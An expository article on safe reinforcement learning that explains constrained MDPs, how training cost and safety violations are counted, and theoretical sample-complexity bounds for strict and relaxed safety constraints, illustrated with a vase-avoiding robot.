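# The training cost of safe reinforcement learning and its trade-off with sample efficiency

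## Reinforcement learning, safety constraints and how training expense is counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, observes the results, and receives a numerical score called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harmful behaviour. For example, a robot should learn its task without injuring anyone, and a power-grid controller should learn without damaging the grid. Trial and error can conflict with these limits, since an agent may discover an unknown danger by running into it. Many safe methods also train a second component alongside the agent's main behaviour, and that component may need experience of its own. Researchers measure training requirements in several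 ways, and how much safety adds to them depends on the measure.

### A robot, a room and some vases

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a room with vases on the floor. The state is the situation at one moment, which consists of the robot's position and speed and the locations of the vases and the far door. An action is a command to turn or drive. After each action, the environment produces a new state and a reward, perhaps a small bonus for every centimetre gained towards the door. Taking one action and observing the result is an interaction, or a sample. One attempt at the crossing is an episode, which in this example lasts 200 interactions. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

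The robot's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function gives the total reward the robot can expect from a state onwards under a given policy. The value is high near the door with a clear path and low in a corner behind a row of vases. The robot can use these values to rate an action by where it leads as well as by its immediate reward. It has to estimate them from its own experience, so its estimates are poor early in training.

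Exploration means trying actions whose results are still uncertain. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a factory arm that flails at random when training starts and could hit people working nearby. This does no harm in a simulator, where most training has taken place. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that to change because some settings, such as contact between people and machines, are hard to simulate well.

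### The constrained Markov decision process

An obvious way to protect the vases is to subtract points from the reward for every contact, but Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The robot learns to barge through if the penalty is too small, and it may learn nothing useful if the penalty is too large, because it can avoid breaking anything by standing still. OpenAI makes the same point with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. The alternative is to fix the acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine during training until the car meets that rate.

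The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, turns that alternative into a formal problem. The environment returns two numbers at each step, a reward $r$ and a safety cost $c$, and the task, in the form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, take from Eitan Altman's 1999 book, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d .$$

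Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $J_r(\pi)$ is the average discounted total reward, $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots$, over the episodes that the policy generates, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. $J_c(\pi)$ is the same average with safety cost in place of reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. A policy is feasible if its expected safety cost $J_c(\pi)$ is at most the safety budget $d$. The Slater constant is $d$ minus the expected safety cost of the safest policy.

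With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, hitting a vase at step 100 counts only about 0.37 times as much as hitting one at the start. Ray and colleagues drop the discount in their experiments and set $c=1$ for any step with an unsafe contact and $c=0$ otherwise. The robot here follows the same convention, so a budget of $d=2$ allows an average of two steps with an unsafe contact per crossing.

The constraint limits only the average. A policy that crosses cleanly nine times out of ten and hits vases on twenty steps of the tenth crossing also averages two, so it is feasible. If that is unacceptable, one option is to require the robot to stay in a safe set of states for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$, as in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) work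 out how such constraints relate. The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 contacts per crossing guarantees at most a 5% chance of any contact. But a 5% chance of contact doesn't guarantee that the expected number stays within 0.05, because a crossing with any contact may have many. The survey also covers constraints that must hold with probability 1, which usually give more safety but less reward.

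### Safe at the end, or safe all the way

The formula does not specify which policy it applies to. Training produces a sequence of policies, $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots,\pi_N$, each a revision of the one before, and each controls the robot for a while. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls it "a common mistake" to treat safety as a single concept, and separates safety during training from safety in deployment. For counting training expense, it helps to divide safety during training further, which gives three demands.

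**A safe final policy** requires only that $J_c(\pi_N)\le d$. This is the usual meaning of solving the CMDP, and it places no limit on what happens during training.

An agent can be required to commit few safety violations during training. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) note in *SHAPO* that the safety cost an agent accumulates while learning is proportional to the sum of $J_c(\pi_i)$ over every policy it tried. They want this sum to be small while the final policy still earns a high reward. This requirement is a matter of degree, with no natural threshold for meeting it.

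Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, require $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ for every episode $n$, starting with the first. They allow the agent to perform poorly while it learns, as long as it stays within the budget $d$. This constraint still limits an average, and some hazards call for a limit on every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of motor torque in a robot, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware.

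Suppose the vase robot trains for 500 crossings with $d=2$. It averages ten contacts per crossing for the first 100, then learns to steer and averages one for the remaining 400. The final policy is feasible because its average is below the budget of two. But the robot made 1,400 contacts during training, 1,000 of them in the first 100 crossings, while a robot that averaged one from the beginning would have made 500. The run also fails the demand for safety at all times, because the robot was far over budget for those first 100 crossings. If no vase may ever be touched, the final policy fails too, since it still averages one contact per crossing.

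In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), each method had 5 million training steps and a safety cost limit of 25 per episode. CPO and LAMBDA exceeded the limit for roughly the first 1.5 million steps, close to a third of the run. CERL, the method under test, stayed within the limit throughout but ended with slightly less reward than LAMBDA on one task. Even the final policy can exceed the limit. In the experiments of *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), CPO and a Lagrangian method (one that subtracts safety cost from reward with a weight it adjusts during training) exceeded the limit repeatedly early in training and were still exceeding it after the policy had settled.

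Safety guarantees during training are rare for the most common formulation, which limits expected cost. Wachi and colleagues list eighteen algorithms that learn by interaction under such a limit. In their table, twelve have no safety guarantee, five have one only after convergence, and one, DOPE, has one during training as well. Guarantees during training are much more common among methods designed for limits that apply at every step. These guarantees require prior knowledge, because an agent that knows nothing about a hazard has no basis for avoiding it the first time. Wendl and colleagues, for example, prove that their guarantee holds with high probability, assuming the robot starts with a cautious policy already known to be safe.

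### What a training run uses up

Training expense is everything a method uses to reach its final policy, usually measured by the number of interactions with the environment. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls a method sample efficient if it learns well from only a few samples of the environment. A million interactions may be trivial in simulation, but on a real robot that acts ten times a second, 1.5 million take about 42 hours of driving.

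Safety violations are counted separately from interactions with the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), training stops when the agent reaches a set maximum number of either interactions or unsafe trajectories. A robot that moves very slowly across a room may produce few unsafe trajectories but use many interactions.

There is also more than one way to count violations. Counting every unsafe event gives 1,400 for the 500 crossings. Counting only the excess over the budget gives 800, because each of the first 100 crossings went over by eight and the rest stayed within it. Ray and colleagues prefer to count all safety cost, arguing that equal amounts of it usually mean equal risk, whether above or below the threshold.

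Their own headline measure is the cost rate, the sum of all safety cost in training divided by the number of interactions. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step, and the rate allows comparison between runs of different length. Multiplied by the length of an episode, it can also be set directly against $d$. Its weakness appears when the same robot simply keeps driving at one contact per crossing:

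| | After 500 crossings | After 2,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Total contacts | 1,400 | 2,900 |
| Contacts per interaction | 0.014 | 0.00725 |
| Average contacts per crossing | 2.8 | 1.45 |

The average episode is over the budget of 2 after 500 crossings but well under it after 2,000, even though the first 100 crossings were just as bad, the robot has learned nothing new, and the number of contacts has more than doubled. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run could "average away" early badness, and that a run whose safety cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. A cost rate is therefore informative for comparing runs of similar length, but much less so without the total or the learning curve beside it.

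Totals and rates do not show how harm is spread over episodes. Mani and colleagues report the cost rate on some tasks and total failures on others. Because a policy with a low average can still produce a rare disaster, they also look at the worst episodes, for instance by measuring the 95th percentile of safety cost per episode.

Published results rarely include the hours people spend on training. Someone has to pick up objects the robot knocks over, carry the robot back to the start, and perhaps watch with a hand on the stop button. Wendl and colleagues mention an earlier method with safety guarantees that relied on manual resets of the system at every time step. These resets are no burden in a simulator, but on hardware they could easily take more effort than the rest of training.

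Computation is the remaining training expense, and it can change independently of the others. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) compares a new algorithm with an older one that also certifies states as safe before visiting them. The two performed equally well in a simulated grid, but the new one expanded its certified region in less wall-clock time and with much less computation. Such an improvement saves processor time but does not necessarily reduce the number of steps a robot must take.

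### Four kinds of learning method

The number of interactions a method needs depends heavily on how it uses each one. An on-policy method improves the same policy that is currently controlling the robot. When that policy changes, the method largely discards the earlier interactions because they no longer reflect how the robot behaves. An off-policy method can learn one policy from data collected by another, so it can reuse earlier interactions or learn from a human driver or a conventional controller. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes on-policy methods as tending to be simpler and more reliable, while off-policy learning can be less stable and in practice slower to converge. Off-policy methods can also learn about several policies from the same data, which is useful when a safety component needs training too.

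Reinforcement learning methods also differ in whether they learn to predict the environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes model-free methods, which learn a policy or value function directly from experience, from model-based methods, which first learn how the environment behaves and then use that model to find a policy. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an algorithm as model-free if it uses substantially less memory than storing a full model would require. The monograph also finds that model-based methods can often reach the best possible sample complexity, meaning the fewest interactions for a given accuracy, but use more memory and computation to do so.

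A model saves the robot some practice around real vases by letting it practise in simulation. This saving holds only if the model's predictions are good, a condition that *Learning to Play* applies to the whole approach. If the model underestimates how far the robot's wheels slide on a polished floor, the robot will make a tight turn successfully in simulation, however often it practises, but hit the vase when it tries the same turn on the real floor.

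## The argument that safety adds training, premise by premise

A model of how the wheels slide on a polished floor is one example of a component that a safe method may train in addition to the policy. Other components estimate danger, block actions or take over the controls. Each has to learn from data, and for a real robot the most direct source of data is more driving among the vases. This worry underlies a common argument with four premises:

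1. Many safety methods learn something besides the task policy.
2. Whatever a method learns, it needs data to learn it.
3. The data come from further interactions, and these bring further violations.
4. Interactions spent on safety do not teach the task, so safety competes with sample efficiency.

If all four premises hold, a method meant to protect the vases could break more of them because it needs so many more crossings.

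### The complaint in the literature

Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, write that existing CMDP algorithms have low sample efficiency, which slows convergence and brings "heightened exposure to unsafe behaviors during training". They add that a separate recovery policy, which steers the agent out of danger, "might necessitate a larger sample size". Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, write that methods that start with some safety knowledge "may necessitate numerous interactions with the environment" before they find an adequate policy. These methods may use a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, or begin from a policy already known to be safe. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name sample efficiency and safety as the two fundamental barriers to training during deployment. They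 argue that because the agent is uncertain how the system will respond, every interaction is exploratory and "may cause catastrophic failures".

Mhamed and Gu mainly blame slow learning for violations, while Yang and colleagues suspect that safety measures slow the learning. If both are right, a slow learner needs protection that makes it even slower. But the claims about safety measures are hedged with "may" and "might", and they appear as motivation for new methods, not as measurements. Both groups respond by training another component. Mhamed and Gu add a safety critic, a learned estimate of how likely an action is to lead to a violation later, and Yang and colleagues add a guide policy. They evidently expect the new component to save more training than it requires.

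### Four kinds of extra training

Some methods learn to estimate safety from the same interactions they use to learn the task. SAC-Lagrangian, the off-policy method that Yang and colleagues build on, estimates future reward and future safety cost separately. Each stored interaction records both reward and cost, so it can improve both estimates. The safety estimate always adds computation, but it adds interactions only if it takes longer to become accurate than the reward estimate, or if reward and safety require conflicting changes to the policy. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) describes such conflicts as requiring "meticulous balancing and more samples to achieve accuracy".

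A separate pretraining phase adds data collection before the task begins. *Bresa* (2025), a method for robots that work in contact with objects, pretrains a safety critic on simple movements collected by a program. The critic keeps learning during the task, alongside a recovery policy. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) also trains a safety policy first, and the main cause of its remaining failures was too little pretraining in some regions of the state space.

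Yang and colleagues also train their guide in advance, in a laboratory or simulator where violations are acceptable. The guide has no access to the reward for the later task, so one guide can help with many tasks. They measure safety only from the start of the real task, which excludes the guide's own training.

Human data and labels also add to training. *SEVI* (2026) trains a recovery policy on recordings of people steering a robot out of near-failures by remote control. It uses 150 recordings for each simulated task and 200 for inserting a USB plug with a real robot. People can also label states as safe or unsafe, but the agent may have to reach an unsafe state before anyone can label it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) avoids this by asking people about artificially generated behaviour. Recording and labelling both take human hours that aren't included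 in a count of the agent's interactions.

Tuning requires repeated runs. A designer who sets a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour may need a whole run to test each guess. Methods without a fixed penalty have other settings that need tuning. Vignola and colleagues note that earlier model-based methods often need careful tuning of the bonuses that encourage exploration.

A learning curve for the chosen settings leaves out the discarded runs, and this omission can be large. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) tried three settings for each of two rival methods on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. This took 59 runs, and the average falls they report for each setting add up to about 168,000. Falls are acceptable in a simulator, but this many would make the tuning alone infeasible on a physical robot.

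### More steps against fewer violations per step

Suppose an ordinary method needs $N$ interactions to reach a given level of performance, with an average of $p$ violations per interaction. Its expected number of violations is $V=Np$. The violation rate can change during training, because $p$ is an average over the whole run. Now suppose a safe method needs $k$ times as many interactions to reach the same performance but divides the violation rate by $m$. Its expected number of violations is

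$$V_{\text{safe}} = kN\cdot\frac{p}{m}=\frac{k}{m}\,V .$$

The safe method causes fewer violations if $k$ is smaller than $m$, and more if $k$ is larger. The following numbers are invented, with each step in contact with a vase counted as one violation:

| | Interactions | Violation rate | Violations | $k/m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 1 million | 2% | 20,000 | 1 |
| Safe method, $k=4$ | 4 million | 0.4% | 16,000 | 0.8 |
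| Safe method, $k=6$ | 6 million | 0.4% | 24,000 | 1.2 |

Both safe runs cut the violation rate to a fifth, so $m=5$ and they break even at 5 million interactions. A safe run that takes longer than that does more damage in total, even though the robot is much safer on any given step.

How much this matters depends on the safety requirement. If only the final policy has to be safe, violations during training don't count, and safety adds only the fourfold or sixfold increase in interactions. If no violation is acceptable at any time, both safe runs fail badly. For a 90% chance of completing 4 million steps without a violation, the violation rate would have to be about one in 38 million steps, assuming violations are independent. The ratio $k/m$ is most useful between these extremes, where each violation is undesirable but tolerable.

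It also has to compare runs that reach the same performance, because a longer run can have a lower violation rate without having fewer violations, as with the 2,000 crossings. Daneshmand and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure they call falls-to-success, which counts the falls before the average reward reaches a set threshold and stays there. A run that never reaches the threshold counts as unsolved, so a robot can't get a perfect score by standing still.

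Pretraining adds its own violations. If it takes $N_0$ interactions at a violation rate of $p_0$, and $n$ later training runs share the result, the expected number of violations per run becomes

$$V_{\text{total}}=\frac{k}{m}\,Np+\frac{N_0p_0}{n}.$$

In the invented example, half a million pretraining steps at a 2% violation rate would add 10,000 violations. This would bring the total for the safe run with 4 million interactions to 26,000, more than the ordinary method's 20,000. But if the robot reused the pretrained component while learning to cross three rooms, the average would be about 19,300 violations per room, slightly fewer than with the ordinary method.

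Daneshmand and colleagues provide the figures for a real version of this calculation. They trained three simulated robots with SafeExplorer, in which a pretrained recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves a region the designer has marked as safe. They compared it with PPO, a standard on-policy method, trained for the same number of task steps without a recovery policy.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
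|---|---|---|---|
| Task steps, both methods | 8 million | 8 million | 16 million |
| Extra steps to pretrain recovery | 5 million | 3 million | 10 million |
| Falls with PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls with SafeExplorer, task only | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Falls in pretraining | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Reduction in falls, task only | 255× | 43× | 21× |
| Reduction with pretraining, one run | 21.3× | 2.0× | 2.8× |
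| Reduction with pretraining, shared by 40 runs | 200× | 29× | 18× |

On Ant, SafeExplorer reduces falls 43-fold, but only twofold when all the pretraining falls are counted toward a single run. Nearly all of SafeExplorer's falls happened before task training began. The authors acknowledge that these falls have been "moved into a phase where failures are cheap and controlled", not eliminated. Dividing the pretraining falls among 40 runs that share the recovery policy, as in their study, restores most of the benefit.

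These figures slightly favor SafeExplorer because the authors used recovery policies saved partway through pretraining and counted falls only up to that point. Counting falls to the end of pretraining lowers the single-run reductions to 18.2×, 1.7× and 2.6×. The HalfCheetah pretraining count is less certain than the others because it comes from an older version of the training program, which ended episodes early under a rule the authors no longer have.

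### Where each premise could fail

Premise 1 doesn't apply to a shield that an engineer writes by hand. A rule that cuts the motors within 20 centimetres of a vase works from the first crossing without any learning. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out more generally that an agent with full advance knowledge of the safety constraint doesn't need to discover which actions are catastrophic, but warns that such knowledge may not be available in practice. The 20-centimetre rule, for example, requires a sensor that can recognise vases, and it doesn't protect the glass lamp unless the engineer thought to include it.

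Even a shield that learns nothing can change how much training the policy needs. It might block useful experience, or, as *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) argues, it might save interactions by preventing unsafe attempts. To measure the effect, one can train the same agent on the same task with a hand-written shield, a learned shield and no shield, then compare the interactions and engineering hours each setup needs to reach the same reward.

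Premise 2 is hard to deny for any learned component, but it doesn't specify how much data a safety component needs or whether the data must be new. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) argues that learning which actions are unsafe differs from learning the best policy, and that an agent can do it separately and more efficiently. This makes sense when one contact is enough to rule out an action. The robot can learn to avoid an action after breaking one vase, but it may have to drive two safe routes many times to learn which is faster.

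The data may also already exist, since off-policy methods can reuse stored interactions. However, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes existing safe methods as mostly on-policy. Data can also come from simulation. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), agents train entirely inside a learned simulator, so they enter no unsafe real states during training.

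Daneshmand and colleagues point out that learning from a fixed dataset adds no new falls but depends on data whose collection had its own failures. A fair test of premise 2 would therefore measure how accurate the safety component becomes as the number of new real interactions grows, and count any violations that occurred while people collected the old data or built the simulator.

The objection to premise 3 is that although more interactions bring more opportunities for violations, a low enough violation rate can outweigh them. Reaching a low rate is difficult because the agent may not know an action is dangerous until it tries it. OpenAI set the goal of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Asking people about imagined behaviour is one way to work towards this goal, and a safety critic that generalises from near misses might be another.

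To decide whether premise 3 holds for a particular method, we need $k$, $m$ and the pretraining term, all measured at the same level of performance. A table of final rewards and safety costs contains none of these. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, also reports the violations accumulated over training and a measure of how early each method reaches high reward. On one of its tasks, all but one of the methods exceeded the safety limit during training, but every method met it at the end, so the final results alone would not show these violations.

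Contrary to premise 4, a single interaction can teach both the task and safety. When the robot clips a vase on a tight turn, the same few steps contain information about how the wheels slide, where the vase stood and how much time the shortcut would have saved. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) builds on this overlap by training a model of safety alongside the policy. Ray and colleagues conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s also helps the agent learn efficiently, because algorithms that exploit the structure of a problem search a narrower set of solutions. A rule against striking people also remains useful when the robot moves on to a new task, so the robot may not have to relearn it.

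A theoretical result can support this objection only if it is precise about the number of samples. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proves that its method's convergence bound is asymptotically no worse than that of standard reinforcement learning. Such a bound describes how error shrinks as training grows very long, and it usually ignores constant factors, so a method that always needed four times as many interactions could satisfy it.

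An experiment on premise 4 should compare three agents over the same number of interactions: one without a safety component, one that learns the component during training, and one that starts with a finished component. The third agent is necessary because safety can reduce reward even when it requires no extra learning. A robot that has to go around vases takes a longer route than one that drives through them, however well both are trained. The difference in reward between the first and third agents reflects the effect of restricting behaviour. Any further difference between the third and second agents reflects the effect of having to learn the component.

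## What theory proves about the extra samples

A theorem can give the number of samples needed for the hardest problem of a given size, with and without a safety constraint, whereas an experiment covers only the tasks and methods tested. For problems with finitely many states, the constraint does not change the order of the sample count if the finished policy may exceed its safety budget by a small error. If no excess is allowed, the count can grow by a factor of hundreds or thousands, depending on how far below the budget the safest policy stays.

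### The quantities in the bounds

The sample complexity is the number of samples a learner needs to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose expected reward is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible within the safety budget. It depends on the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. The bounds below, written as "of order" a formula, omit constant and logarithmic factors.

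Many of these theorems assume the learner has a generative model, meaning a simulator it can query at any state and action (unrelated to the generative models that write text). The learner names a position and a command, and the simulator returns a next state drawn with the correct probability. The learner can therefore ask about the corner behind the vases without first driving there. Each answer counts as one sample.

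In this section, a policy violates the constraint if its expected safety cost $J_c(\pi)$ exceeds the budget $d$, so a policy can occasionally hit a vase without violating it. Strict feasibility requires the finished policy to satisfy $J_c(\pi)\le d$, while relaxed feasibility allows a small excess, $J_c(\pi)\le d+\varepsilon$.

The strict bounds also depend on the Slater constant, written $\zeta$:

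$$\zeta = d-\min_{\pi}J_c(\pi).$$

If the vase robot has a budget of two contacts per crossing and its most careful policy averages half a contact, then $\zeta=2-0.5=1.5$. When reward and safety cost both lie between 0 and 1 at each step, neither their discounted totals nor $\zeta$ can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### The same algorithm with a looser or tighter budget

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove these orders for a learner with a generative model:

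$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad \text{strict: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The relaxed count is the same as for a problem with no safety constraint, and earlier work had shown that no algorithm can do better on that problem. For the strict count, Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the extra factors in the worst case.

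Their algorithm queries every action in every state equally often and records where each one leads. It uses these records to build an estimated version of the problem, which it solves by a Lagrangian method, returning a mixture of the policies it found along the way. For relaxed feasibility, it plans with a slightly looser budget than the real one so that estimation errors do not rule out the best policy. For strict feasibility, it plans with a budget slightly tighter than the real one.

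The relaxed result contradicts premise 4, that samples used for safety do not help the learner learn the task. All the samples help estimate where actions lead, and the same estimates predict both reward and safety cost. In the earlier notation, the safe learner needs $k$ times as many interactions, where $k$ is now a constant that does not grow with the size of the problem, though it need not equal one.

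An earlier algorithm for relaxed feasibility had an upper bound with $S^2$ in place of $S$. For a problem with 1,000 states, that overstated the number of samples needed under a constraint by a factor of 1,000. Proving that a constraint requires more samples takes a lower bound, because an upper bound shows only that a certain number is enough, and a better proof may reduce that number.

### Why a strict budget takes more samples

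Every estimate of safety cost has some error, say at most $\Delta$. A learner that plans with the full budget $d$ may therefore return a policy whose true safety cost is as high as $d+\Delta$. To be sure of staying within the budget, it has to plan with the tighter limit $d-\Delta$, which can reduce its reward. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, bound this reduction by mixing two policies, as shown below for the discounted setting.

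1. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the full budget. At the start of each attempt, follow the safest policy with probability $\Delta/\zeta$ and $\pi^*$ otherwise. The safest policy has a safety cost of $d-\zeta$, so the mixture meets the tighter limit:

$$\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\Big)d+\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}(d-\zeta)=d-\Delta .$$

2. The mixture loses reward only on the attempts that follow the safest policy. Total reward cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the average loss is at most $\Delta/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. The best policy within the tighter limit does at least as well as this mixture.

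3. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the learner needs $\Delta$ to be about $\varepsilon\zeta(1-\gamma)$ or smaller.

4. Estimating a policy's total to within $\Delta$ takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2)$ samples for each state and action. Substituting the value of $\Delta$ from step 3 gives $1/((1-\gamma)^5\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$, and multiplying by $SA$ gives the strict bound.

When $\zeta$ is small, even a slight tightening of the limit can lose much of the reward gained from taking risks. Suppose the vase robot's budget is two contacts per crossing and its safest policy averages one, so $\zeta=1$. Tightening the limit by 0.1 means driving the safest way on one crossing in ten, so the robot gives up at most a tenth of that reward. If the safest policy averages 1.9 contacts, then $\zeta=0.1$, and the same tightening forces the robot to drive the safest way every time. To give up at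 most a tenth of the reward, it could tighten the limit by no more than 0.01.

It would then have to estimate its average number of contacts ten times as precisely. If the number of contacts per crossing has a standard deviation of two, the standard error is 0.1 after 400 crossings, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 40,000.

The extra samples therefore go towards reward as well as safety. If $\zeta$ is at least $\varepsilon$, a learner could run the relaxed algorithm with a budget of $d-\varepsilon$. The final policy might exceed that reduced budget by $\varepsilon$ but would still be within $d$. This takes only the relaxed number of samples, but the policy may fall short of the best reward by as much as $\varepsilon+\varepsilon/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\zeta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 1.1 out of a possible 10. The strict bound applies to a learner that must both stay within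 the budget and come within 0.1 of the best reward.

### Why no algorithm can avoid it

The mixing argument shows that the larger number of samples is enough. Vaswani and colleagues explain why it is also necessary with an example that has two actions and no states to move between. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bold action earns 10 but exceeds the safety budget by $\zeta$, while the cautious action earns nothing and stays under the budget by $\zeta$. The best policy chooses each action half the time, which uses the whole budget and earns 5.

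Suppose the learner overestimates the safety cost of the cautious action by 0.1 and gets everything else right. If $\zeta=1$, it has to choose the cautious action about 53% of the time, and earns about 4.74. If $\zeta=0.1$, the cautious action only just meets the budget by its estimate, so it never chooses the bold one and earns nothing. If it underestimated the cost instead, it would choose the bold action too often and exceed the budget.

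The full proof extends this idea to a family of $SA+1$ problems with the same layout. One is the standard version, and each of the others slightly changes the outcome of one action in one state, making that action a little better for both reward and safety. A learner with no constraint could ignore the change, because the direct gain in reward is far below $\varepsilon$. Under a strict budget, the slightly safer action lets the robot take the rewarding route more often, and the total gain can exceed $\varepsilon$. The learner therefore has to test every action in every state closely enough to notice such a change.

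This is a worst case, and many real problems will be easier. The theorem also applies only to small $\varepsilon$ and to discount factors close to 1.

### How large the difference can be

Dividing the strict count by the relaxed one gives

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\zeta^2}.$$

The number of states, the number of actions and the accuracy $\varepsilon$ all cancel. With $\gamma=0.9$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the ratio takes these values:

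| Slater constant $\zeta$ | Share of the largest possible total | Strict samples per relaxed sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10,000 |

The constraint in the top row rules out no policies. The largest possible safety cost is 10, so $\zeta$ can equal 10 only if the budget is also 10, which no policy can exceed. Any constraint that rules out some policies has a ratio above 1.

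The ratio also rises as the budget shrinks. Safety cost is never negative, so $\zeta$ cannot be larger than $d$, even if some policy is perfectly safe. A budget of 0.05 therefore gives a ratio of at least 40,000 at the same discount factor. With a budget of zero, there is no gap and the bound becomes infinite.

Even when the bound is infinite, an agent may still be able to learn to avoid vases altogether, since a single contact may be enough to rule out an action. The difficulty in these theorems comes from using almost all of a budget without exceeding it.

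The algorithm also requires $\zeta$ as an input. Vaswani and colleagues show that it can estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of two from about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ further queries. This number is at most of the same order as the strict count, so it does not change the comparison.

### Learning by driving instead of querying

A real robot can't ask what would happen in a distant corner. It has to drive there, and it may hit something on the way. Liu and colleagues study this online setting, in which the agent learns from complete episodes of $H$ steps. They prove that these numbers of episodes are sufficient:

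$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad \text{strict: }\frac{SAH^5}{\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The relaxed sample count again matches the lower bound for learning without a constraint. For the strict count, Liu and colleagues apply the lower bound that Vaswani and colleagues proved for learners with a generative model. Such a learner can simulate whole episodes, so it could run any online method. If an online method needed fewer samples than the bound, the learner would too, which would contradict the bound.

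The ratio is now $H^2/\zeta^2$. The vase robot takes 200 steps per crossing, so $H = 200$, and its budget is two contacts, so $\zeta$ is at most 2. The ratio is therefore at least 10,000. If relaxed feasibility took 500 crossings, strict feasibility would take at least 5 million.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm never uses a known safe policy, although they say in their review of earlier work that they build on the assumption of one with a known safety cost. Its only safety inputs are the budget, the rule for scoring safety cost, and $\zeta$. It also explores optimistically, adding a bonus to the reward of actions it has rarely tried and subtracting a bonus from their safety cost, so a narrow gap between two vases looks both fast and safe until the robot has tried it.

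"Zero violation" in their strict result describes the policy that the algorithm returns after training. For training itself, they bound

$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big)_{+},$$

where $K$ is the number of episodes, $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, and the plus sign replaces a negative total with zero. Careful episodes can cancel reckless ones in this sum. The robot in the earlier example went 800 contacts over budget in its first 100 crossings, then averaged one contact, which is one below the budget. After 900 crossings, the sum is zero.

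The returned policy can hide the same problem, because it is a mixture of every policy used in training. The robot would draw one of its 900 policies at random before each crossing. One time in nine it would get an early policy that averages ten contacts, yet the mixture satisfies the strict budget because it averages exactly two. An engineer would probably prefer to keep only the later policies, but the theorem does not cover that choice.

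DOPE, which Wachi and colleagues also list as safe during training, relies on a known safe policy. The figures Liu and colleagues give for DOPE imply a bound of about $S^2AH^6/((d-c_0)^2\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, where $c_0$ is the safety cost of the known policy. This is $SH$ times the strict count above, even if the known policy is the safest possible. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra factors to a loose step in the proof, and nobody has shown that safety throughout training requires this many episodes.

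### Several constraints and long-run averages

A robot may have separate limits on broken vases, motor heat and time spent near people. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the method of Vaswani and colleagues to $q$ such constraints. The relaxed bound grows by a factor of $q$ and the strict bound by $q^3$, so ten constraints would multiply the first by 10 and the second by 1,000.

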